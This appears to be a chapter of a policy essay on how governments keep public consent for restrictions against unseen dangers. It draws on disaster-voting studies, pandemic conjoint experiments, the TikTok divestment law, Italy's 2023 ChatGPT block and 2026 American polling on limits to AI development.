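If voters notice only disasters, politicians have little reason to prevent them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

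Preparedness spending was far smaller than relief spending, so any reward from voters for preparedness would be hard to detect. Few voters can have known about the preparedness work, because a strengthened culvert does not carry the government's name as a relief cheque does. The result may therefore reflect voters' lack of awareness more than ingratitude.

Later research supports the finding on relief. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the governing party's vote in the flooded areas by about 7 percentage points a month later, and that around a quarter of that gain survived until the 2005 election. The finding on preparedness is harder to test, because researchers need to compare places that differ in how well they prepared but not in much else.

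In *Preventing Prevention*, Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) offer a mathematical model in which voters have a sensible reason not to reward prevention. Voters cannot tell whether a politician who spends money on it has seen a real danger or wants to enrich contractors. After a flood, everybody can see that the money is needed. If the model is right, voters need some way to check that the danger exists, and telling them to be more far-sighted will not help much.

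### Evidence of a disaster that did not happen

Useful evidence is something people would see only if the danger was real. A quiet outcome does not qualify, but a bank's program crashing in a trial run and the wrong results from Sheffield do, because both show what the fault did when nobody had corrected it.

Places that took no precautions can provide a comparison only if they faced the same danger. Italy's quiet New Year was weaker evidence than it looked because other countries had already made some of the repairs it needed. For a disease, researchers can count deaths properly afterwards, as Dawood and colleagues did. But their estimate appeared two years after the Council of Europe's criticism, when most people had stopped paying attention and had no reason to revise their opinion.

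A trial can show the public the evidence of a foiled plot. The red alert of August 2006 followed arrests in Britain, and the government immediately banned passengers from taking most liquids on board. The ban could seem absurd to people giving up bottles of water. In 2009, after months of evidence reported in the newspapers, a London jury convicted three men of conspiring to blow up airliners with explosives disguised as soft drinks. The public rarely gets such a full account of a disaster that did not happen, and in this case it had to wait three years.

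## Which features of a measure help it keep consent?

A government can rarely show the public a disaster that it prevented. But it can choose how long a restriction lasts, whom it exempts, who approves it and how frankly officials explain it. It is hard to tell from real emergencies which of these choices affect consent, because governments tend to impose longer and stricter rules when the danger is greater. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, where they can vary the measure and hold the danger fixed.

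In a conjoint experiment, which is much like a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between two packages, each with several features. The researchers vary the features separately, often at random. If people choose long lockdowns less often than short ones across many pairs, length must be the reason, because the other differences average out. Researchers can then compare the features to estimate how much of one people would accept in return for another, such as how many deaths they would accept to end a lockdown a week sooner.

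### The price of a week

*Public acceptability of non-pharmaceutical interventions to control a pandemic in the UK* (Loría-Rebolledo, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) asked 4,120 adults to make eight such choices each in late 2020. The table shows how many excess deaths the average respondent in England treated as equally bad as each burden.

| Burden | Equivalent excess deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
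| One more week of lockdown | 0.20 |
| One more job lost in every 100 | 0.20 |
| A 10 percent fall in the household's spending power | 0.88 |
| The strictest of four levels of restriction instead of the second mildest | 3.72 |

The strictness of the measures mattered far more than whether they lasted a few weeks longer or shorter. English respondents preferred the second-mildest level to the mildest, so they were not simply against rules. About one in five respondents always chose the package with the fewest deaths, whatever else it contained.

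The same figures suggest that protecting a tenth of a household's spending power would offset about four extra weeks of lockdown. The experiment varied losses, not payments, so this is only an inference about compensation. People may feel differently about a government cheque than about wages they never lost.

Income also mattered greatly elsewhere. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that respondents in Portugal weighed losing 30 percent of their income instead of 10 percent as heavily as about 47 deaths a day, and a strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions as heavily as about 24. In *Pandemic Fatigue and Preferences for COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures*, a Chinese experiment, only the risk of infection mattered more than lost income. Results conflict on how long measures last. Belle and Cantarelli (2022), in *Your money your life or your freedom*, found that length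 made little difference once respondents knew how much income and how many lives would be lost under a package. The British packages included similar information, but length still mattered.

Settele and Shupe (2020), in *Lives or Livelihoods?*, tested how beliefs about economic damage and deaths affect support for shutdowns. In April 2020 they told half of 8,861 Americans about research on the 1918 influenza, which suggested that a city that shut for two months longer than another had ended up with slightly lower unemployment. All respondents then saw projected deaths for shutdowns of zero to six months and chose a length, but some saw projections based on a much deadlier virus than others did. When people's estimate of the economic damage fell by one standard deviation, they wanted a shutdown 13 days longer. When the projected deaths seemed one standard deviation higher, they wanted one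 11 days longer. The average choice was about four months, so neither effect was very large, but expecting less economic damage increased support about as much as seeing the death toll as higher. A government whose warnings people doubt could therefore build support by telling them that a measure will do less economic damage than they expect, provided this is true.

### Exemptions and penalties

*Trading Liberties* (Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues, 2023) reports a September 2021 survey that asked 10,525 Germans to choose between restrictions that differed in strictness and in who was exempt. The researchers also varied how much worse the pandemic was about to get in the scenarios they described. Respondents wanted stricter rules when the outlook was worse, but they preferred exemptions for vaccinated people in every scenario. When the outlook was only moderately bad, the average respondent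 was about as happy with the strictest rules and an exemption for vaccinated people as with the mildest rules for everybody.

Most respondents had been vaccinated, so the exemptions they favored would apply to them. Unvaccinated people wanted the loosest rules however bad the pandemic became, and strict rules lowered their trust in the government even though average trust rose. They particularly disliked exemptions that they could not get by testing negative. An exemption can therefore win majority support while alienating the people whose cooperation the government still needs. Wartime rationing, by contrast, gave everyone equal shares, though vaccinated Germans may have felt that they had already done their part.

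There is less evidence on penalties. Most of Settele and Shupe's respondents wanted higher fines, but the researchers did not vary the fines to see whether support would fall. Experiments on compulsion give mixed results. The Chinese respondents preferred compulsory contact tracing to voluntary tracing, whereas Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Schmelz in which people objected more to a compulsory tracing app than to limits on their movement. An app that records whom someone has met may feel more intrusive than a closed restaurant, especially to people who distrust the state.

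### Fixed end dates

Lawyers and civil liberties groups often recommend a sunset clause, which makes a measure lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The lockdown experiments do not test sunset clauses, because they varied a measure's length and not whether the law guaranteed its end. Settele and Shupe cite a study by Briscese and colleagues in which people were less willing to comply with longer hypothetical lockdowns. That gives governments a reason to announce a short period, but repeatedly extending it may annoy people more than honestly announcing a long one.

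The earlier decision rule can be used to estimate when an end date would help. The distrustful person in that example saw a 1-in-10 chance of losing a freedom permanently, which raised the total against the measure to 14, compared with 11.5 in its favour. A sunset clause would change this person's mind only if it lowered the perceived chance to less than 1 in 26. People who know the history may not find such a clause that reassuring. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

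### Does it matter who approves the measure?

Americans say they dislike presidents who act alone. Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), described imaginary presidential candidates to about 1,700 people. Some read that a candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others that the candidate would act without it. Support for the candidate who would act alone was 12 points lower on medical marijuana, 9 points lower on corporate taxes and 3 points lower on sending troops to Eastern Europe, though the last difference could be due to chance. Support fell most among people who agreed with the candidate's aim, so a president who bypasses Congress may alienate likely supporters.

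This penalty did not appear in a real emergency. For *Executive Power in Crisis* (2021), Lowande and Rogowski asked more than 8,000 Americans on 30 March 2020 about 11 possible responses to the pandemic, including a ban on travel between states. Some respondents read that President Trump had signed an executive order, and others that he and Republicans in Congress had passed a law. Support was almost the same either way, and the largest difference, 5 points, favoured the executive order. People in badly hit areas were no more tolerant of orders than people elsewhere. More than a third of respondents supported delaying that November's elections.

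The two experiments differed in the politicians involved as well as in the presence of a crisis, so they do not establish that people stop caring about procedure in a crisis. The imaginary candidates had no party, whereas nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump. In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, Christenson and Kriner (2017) ran five experiments and concluded that party loyalty and views of the policy almost entirely outweigh constitutional concerns when people judge concrete actions by real presidents. The penalty might therefore have disappeared without any emergency. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict* also notes that presidents tend to act alone when Congress is deadlocked, so the realistic alternative to an order is often no policy.

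Legislators can still considerably reduce support for a measure by attacking it. Christenson and Kriner found in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (2017) that objections from Congress reduced support for executive action across a range of policies. A vote in the legislature may therefore help mainly by committing politicians who would otherwise criticise the measure. This resembles Brody's explanation of rallies, in which support lasts as long as the opposition keeps quiet. If so, a law passed by one party should add little support, and Lowande and Rogowski tested only that kind of law.

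In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues tested the effect of joint proposals from both political sides on 12,955 people in seven countries. Respondents rated the same policies on a seven-point scale from opposition to support, with zero in the middle. Average support was 0.66 when the policy came from the other side's politicians, 0.93 when it came from both sides together, 0.99 when it came from nonpartisan experts and 1.00 when it came from the respondent's own side. A joint proposal raised support among opponents and barely lowered it among supporters. The gain was modest, however, as whether the policy put public health or the economy first made almost three times as much difference as whether it came from both sides or only from the other one.

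The experts in this experiment proposed policies, whereas independent reviewers check the government's evidence and say if it is wrong, as the Baruch committee did with the rubber figures. Support for a policy that experts propose does not show that their review would win support for one that politicians propose. A review could also expose disagreement, and research on scientific uncertainty suggests that people react worst when experts contradict each other. That is not a good reason to avoid review, since hidden disagreements tend to come out anyway, but a government cannot count on review to raise support.

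### Admitting the drawbacks

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues found that openness about a hypothetical vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. They gave more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, different descriptions of the vaccine. Some descriptions openly stated drawbacks, such as being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

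The choice between support now and support later is less stark than it seems. A government with a flawed vaccine cannot honestly describe a perfect one, so its real alternative to candour is vagueness. Vague reassurance, such as calling the side effects "acceptable", reduced trust and was hardly any better than candour at persuading people to take the vaccine.

For *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 people in Britain an estimate of how safe or how effective a hypothetical vaccine was in December 2020. Some saw a single figure, and others also saw the range within which the true figure probably lay. Adding the range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. Later in the survey, respondents learned that the vaccine had performed worse than the estimate, at the pessimistic end of the range. Those who had seen a range for effectiveness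 were then more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the single figure. The difference for safety was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

The benefit was small, partly because the bad news did little damage. Respondents also received both messages within one survey, while a real government might have to correct itself months later, after its critics have exploited the mistake. Still, the result suggests a simple way to judge when candour is worthwhile. Suppose giving a range lowers support by 2 points today but prevents a 5-point loss if the estimate proves too optimistic. Candour then raises expected support whenever the chance of that error is above 40 percent. Early estimates of a new and invisible danger are often wrong, so that condition should be fairly easy to meet. In the British experiment the immediate loss of support was close to zero,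 so candour would be worthwhile even if bad news were unlikely.

Neither study involved a compulsory restriction. People told of a vaccine's faults can decline it, but people told of a curfew's faults still have to stay in and may resent it more. But candour could also matter more for a curfew, because the government needs the same people to cooperate every night.

### Would people do what they say?

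Respondents in these experiments give up nothing by choosing a package, and they see no advertisements against it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the choices are hypothetical and cite a study by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto that compared survey choices with real ones. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, after sending voters a leaflet about each applicant. The researchers later showed similar profiles to survey respondents. In the best-performing survey design, the estimated effects of an applicant's characteristics, such as country of origin, were on average within about 2 percentage points of those in the real votes.

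Those voters, however, were deciding about somebody else and lost nothing by their choice. The comparison supports using such surveys to study consent, which people also express by voting. It is much weaker evidence for using them to study compliance, which also depends on whether people can afford to obey.

In England, the choices people made in the experiment fit what they later said about a real lockdown. Loría-Rebolledo and colleagues found the English more averse to strict lockdowns than people in the rest of the UK, and most respondents would accept some extra deaths to avoid one. Yet the great majority of the public supported the national lockdown of January 2021. The researchers estimated that a one-week strict lockdown had to prevent about 14,000 deaths in England for the public to consider it worthwhile. More than 1,000 people a day were dying in Britain that January, so many people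 could reasonably think a strict lockdown would meet that threshold.

Switzerland again offers the best comparison for a measure that faced organised opposition. In November 2021, after large protests and a hard-fought campaign, it held a referendum on its COVID-19 law. The law was the basis for a certificate that admitted people to restaurants and events if they had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. Voters had by then lived with the certificate for weeks, and 62 percent of them approved the law. Based on the German experiment, one would expect this result from a largely vaccinated public. But the law also covered financial aid for businesses and workers, so some voters may have supported it for that aid.

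## What happened when governments restricted popular technology over a danger users could not see?

Swiss voters knew what COVID-19 had done to their hospitals when they approved the certificate, but Americans had no comparable evidence in 2024, when Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. About a third of American adults used the video app, and they could use it without seeing any sign of the dangers officials described. A year earlier, Italy had cut off ChatGPT for most of a month over how its maker handled personal data, which users could not see either.

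### The case against TikTok

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing-based company. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work (Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*), so the Chinese government could demand data on Americans without anyone outside learning of it. The US Justice Department also argued in court that China could direct ByteDance to manipulate the algorithm that picks each user's videos, to undermine trust in democracy and worsen social divisions (ABC News' *Justice Dept. claims TikTok collected US user views*).

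Some of the evidence was public. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had confirmed that its employees accessed journalists' data. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that the unit TikTok had set up to keep American data separate had to record its decisions on a messaging system that ByteDance controlled in China. This evidence suggested that ByteDance had access to the American business, but not that the Chinese government had asked it to use that access. The Intercept (2024) reported that when a member of Congress asked Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, whether China had used TikTok to collect information on Americans for purposes other than targeting adverts and content, he would only call it a "possibility".

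In July 2024, after the law had passed, the Justice Department made a stronger claim in a filing, citing intelligence that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's demand. The Washington Times (2024) reports that heavy redactions surrounded this passage, so readers could not tell whom the companies had censored or on what subjects. Officials may have had good evidence, but, as with an orange terrorism alert, the public could not check it.

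The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without using the classified material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was glad because TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see the evidence and so could not have answered it. The justices were deciding whether Congress could act on such a risk, not whether China had already exploited it.

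### A ban that lasted less than a day

President Joe Biden signed the law in April 2024. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok starting 19 January 2025, unless TikTok's American operations had separated from Chinese control. The law put no duty on users, but companies such as Apple and Google, which run the app stores, faced fines of up to $5,000 for each user.

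The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok ban on 17 January. But Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, had asked the justices to delay the ban (Free Speech Center), and Biden had said he would not enforce a deadline that fell on the day before he left office (Fitzhenry (2025), in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down anyway for its 170 million American users and returned within a day, before many of them had noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Some users had already moved to Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app with much the same risks, so they either did not believe in the danger or did not care about it.

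Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, he kept renewing the delay for a year. In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's American operations into a joint venture and kept just under 20 percent, while the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle took 15 percent each. Fortune (2026) notes that TikTok had offered similar safeguards years earlier, including storing data in the United States, and that the main difference this time was the ownership.

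Critics dispute whether the deal removed the danger. ByteDance was to keep ownership of the algorithm and license it to the venture, and the Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* concludes that the underlying risks have barely changed. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that the arrangement conflicts with the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm. Senator Ed Markey had criticised the law as rushed but thinks the risk is real. In a letter to the venture, Markey (2026) complained that it had disclosed little about its safeguards after four months.

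In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that an older law banning TikTok from federal devices no longer applied, because the app now "functions independently of ByteDance" (MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026)). The administration lifted the restriction in August, according to Sunil's *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (2026).

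Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), a commentary by a long-standing critic of the ban, calls the affair a moral panic and notes that the concerns faded quickly once investors friendly to Trump had a controlling stake. The concerns may still have been real, since officials had always said the problem was who owned the app. But people who believed the original warnings cannot check whether the danger has gone, and doubters have seen nothing to change their minds.

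### Support fell before the ban was real

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in four surveys whether they would support the government banning TikTok. The table combines the overall results in its *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) with the breakdowns Pew published after each survey. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Republicans who support | Democrats who support | TikTok users who support | Non-users who support |
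|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 60% | 43% | 19% | 60% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% | 50% | 29% | 16% | 47% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 42% | 24% | 10% | 42% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% | 39% | 30% | 12% | 45% |

Of the 16-point decline in support for a TikTok ban, 12 points came by autumn 2023, when efforts in Congress had stalled and the law was still half a year away. This timing does not fit well with the explanation that people liked the idea of a ban until it threatened to happen. Even in summer 2024, with the law signed, half of adults thought a ban unlikely, according to McClain and Dawson (2024), in *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline*. By early 2025 the app had gone offline, yet support was no lower than the previous summer. Fewer people were unsure and more were opposed, so the shutdown may have led some of the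 undecided to take a side.

Trump's change of position also came too late to explain most of the decline. When he came out against a ban in March 2024, Republican support had already fallen by 10 points and Democratic support by 14. But he may have influenced later opinion. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, as Trump came to protect the app, Republican support fell by another 3 points while Democratic support rose by 6, which halved the gap between the parties. This resembles the way partisans followed their leaders in the pandemic, though changes of a few points could partly be chance. Democrats also had cues from their own party. The Sun Journal reported in late 2023 that prominent Democratic politicians had opened TikTok accounts.

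Support for a ban fell by 15 points in two years among people who did not use TikTok, so users' attachment to the app does not explain the decline, although it does explain why so few users ever supported a ban. The steepest early fall was among people aged 65 and over, only about one in eight of whom use TikTok. Their support dropped from 71 to 49 percent in six months (Pew Research Center's *A declining share of adults, and few teens* (2023)), while support among adults under 30 did not change.

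The growth of TikTok's audience had only a small effect on overall support. The table implies that users rose from about a quarter of Pew's respondents to a third. If support within each group had stayed the same, that shift would have lowered overall support by about 4 points. The non-users who joined were presumably those who minded TikTok least, so support among the remaining non-users should have risen, but it fell.

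The effect of doubts about the evidence is harder to test. In Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025), 61 percent of those who opposed a ban, or about one in five adults, said a major reason was the lack of evidence that TikTok was a threat, while 74 percent of opponents named free speech. The share of Americans who considered TikTok a threat to national security fell from 59 percent in May 2023 to 49 percent in early 2025. But Pew asked for reasons only once, so nobody knows whether doubts about the evidence had grown, and people can pick a reason from a list to justify a view they already hold. Support for a ban also fell from 60 to 43 percent among people who knew ByteDance was based in China, so ignorance of the Chinese connection was not the main reason support fell.

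Perhaps the most likely explanation is that support was at a peak during the first survey. Pew conducted it in the days before and after TikTok's chief executive testified to a hostile Congress (CNN, 2023), when warnings about the app were all over the news. The hearings ended, nothing visibly bad happened, and many supporters became unsure. Between March 2023 and summer 2024, support fell by 18 points, while opposition rose by only 6 and uncertainty by 11. That looks more like a temporary surge in support fading than the public turning against the policy, although without an earlier survey we cannot know how high support was before the hearing.

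Pew's question may also understate support for the law Congress passed, because the law gave ByteDance the option of selling TikTok. *More people support than oppose a TikTok ban* (Sousa and Langer, May 2024) reported that more Americans supported than opposed forcing a sale or ban.

Americans do support some restrictions on technology. In a mid-2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that nearly six in ten adults supported banning children under 16 from social media, with support across parties and age groups. Those adults would lose nothing themselves, but people who did not use TikTok would also have lost nothing under a TikTok ban. A parent can watch a child with a phone and form a rough opinion of the harm without relying on an intelligence agency.

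### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced on 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing people's data on a mass scale to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

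A commentary from Bocconi University in Milan criticised the order for not mentioning users' freedom to use the service, and suggested that the authority should have involved its other board members sooner. The danger was unusual because it had little to do with how people used the chatbot. OpenAI had trained its models on text from the internet, so an Italian who had never opened ChatGPT might have had as much reason to complain as a daily user.

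Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported the block's best-known effect, a 50 percent fall in the output of Italian programmers, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The fall was only in releases of finished versions of programs, and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of these programmers released something on a typical day, and the figure for Italians dropped by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the block. The study had fewer than 1,000 such Italians, so about a dozen fewer people released something each day. Broader measures of work showed no clear change, and releases recovered by the middle of the week.

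The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which uses broader measures of output, covers more than 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on output overall. Italians resolved about a third fewer reported problems in their code, but newer users became roughly 10 percent more likely to record any work in the first two days of the block. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving these users wrong answers that took time to fix, or had been distracting them. The economists measured experience crudely, by the age of a GitHub account, and studied only four working days of the block.

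People also began looking for ways around the block immediately. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale of relative interest, and the increase faded over the next three days. People may have stopped searching because they had found a VPN that worked. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by 9 to 10 percent that week, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

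These figures are more trustworthy than the 400 percent increase in VPN traffic that TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported, because that estimate came from a company that sells VPNs. None of the figures measures how many people got back into ChatGPT. The order applied to OpenAI and not to its users, so getting around it is a sign of how much people wanted the chatbot, not of how willing they were to break a rule.

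### Losing a tool and going without a better one

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI now has more than a billion. Many of them have built their work around such systems, so a government that blocked one today could not expect the mild effects that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured. During Italy's 2023 block, programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology. An order blocking every similar system would leave no such substitute.

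People were already using TikTok and ChatGPT when governments restricted them. A limit on training new AI models would leave existing chatbots available, so users would have less reason to object. A VPN would not help anyone evade the limit, because training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips. Users would later go without improvements they would otherwise have received, but most would find it hard to miss a model that nobody had built. Companies that had invested in expectation of better models would notice the effects much sooner.

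Support for a training limit could still fade, as support for a TikTok ban did among people who had never used the app. It could fade faster if companies and intelligence agencies kept the evidence of danger secret, although the TikTok polls cannot show how much secrecy mattered.

Compliance would also depend on a few companies, as it did with TikTok. That makes a measure easier to enforce, but also easier to abandon. Trump could abandon the TikTok law by assuring those companies that nobody would prosecute them, without persuading Congress to repeal it or waiting for the public to defy it.

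## How many people support restrictions on AI now, and how firm is that support?

Restrictions on AI now have more public support in the United States than a TikTok ban had. Polls in 2026 found large majorities in favour of safety rules and slower development. But far fewer wanted development to stop, and opinion shifted sharply when pollsters changed the alternative they offered or mentioned a drawback.

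### Slower, but not stopped

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

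In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These polls followed a wave of public warnings in September from people inside the AI companies, but opinion had been much the same before the warnings, so the polls probably didn't catch a temporary surge like the one the first TikTok survey may have caught. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 percent of 1,330 adults thought in February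 and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68 percent of 1,320 thought so in June and July. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

It is harder to say how many people believe that AI could destroy humanity. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Twenty-two percent agreed and half disagreed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the same week in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. But in September, 63 percent of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and 73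 percent told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Fear may have grown over the summer, but the wording probably explains most of the difference, because people can worry about something without thinking it likely. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI systems acting on their own, so many of the 73 percent may also have had human misuse in mind.

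### A ban against two alternatives

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, depends heavily on the alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation.

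If the same people answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who preferred a ban to no regulation did not prefer a ban to standards. Similarly, 57 percent supported banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38 percent did when the alternative came with safety and security requirements.

Polls on a pause seem to contradict each other partly because they offer respondents different alternatives. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. In September 2026, 68 percent of likely voters backed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, according to Common Dreams. But in the Quinnipiac poll, where respondents could choose slower development instead, only 30 percent wanted a stop. Roughly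 a fifth to a third of Americans therefore seem to want a halt as their first choice, while a majority would accept one if they thought the alternative was unregulated AI. An opponent of a pause could probably win over many of its supporters by offering credible standards.

### Falling behind China

Opinion also depends on which drawback of restrictions the question mentions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent accepted that safety standards might slow development, but the question did not mention another country overtaking the United States, whereas the Politico poll did. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that most respondents to the Politico poll thought AI might destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping a lead over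 other countries.

A Fox News poll from December 2025 also mentioned China but found much more caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox presented caution as a way to protect the country, so respondents could choose it without accepting that the United States would fall behind, whereas Politico's respondents were asked to accept that possibility. The polls were nine months apart and may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a government would lose a lot of support for a slowdown if people came to believe that China would not slow down as well.

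### Polls from campaigners

Some of these figures come from organisations that want AI restricted. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes an official of the AI Policy Network using the results to call for legislation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. Data for Progress, which ran the poll on the pause bill, is a progressive firm. Quinnipiac, Annenberg, Pew and the news organisations have no comparable stake in the outcome.

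The campaigners' results are not obviously inflated. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78 percent chose mandatory standards over no regulation, a smaller share than the 86 percent who supported independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll. But campaigners choose their own questions, and small choices can help their case. The institute described its standards as protection against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, which makes them hard to reject. It also asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, and 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with statements presented this way, and this one mentioned no drawback. When the institute asked whether people supported or opposed particular proposals, support ranged from 59 to 71 percent.

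### Did Trump split the parties?

In June, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers to the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported an off switch, and they were one point apart on whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

In the same weeks, Annenberg found a partisan gap of 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Answering that question means judging a Republican administration, so loyalty to the president probably explains some of the gap. The gap is even wider when a question names politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 73 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald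 Trump. Yet this was the smallest party gap among the eight issues in the survey. A real restriction would be associated with a politician, so the small gaps in June may understate how far the parties would divide over it.

In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and argued that regulation would disadvantage the United States against China, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Meanwhile, Democrats were taking up the issue. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates mentioned technology nearly four times as often on X by mid-October as at the start of the year. Researchers made the count for a group that advocates regulating technology, and it includes subjects other than AI, such as phone bans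 in schools.

If voters followed these cues, as many did over COVID-19, the parties should have moved apart. The table adds three polls to those already described. In early May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that doesn't name the pollster, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters taken in the days after Trump's remarks. A few days later, YouGov asked registered voters how serious the risks were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

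| Question | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI development is moving too fast | YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
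| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
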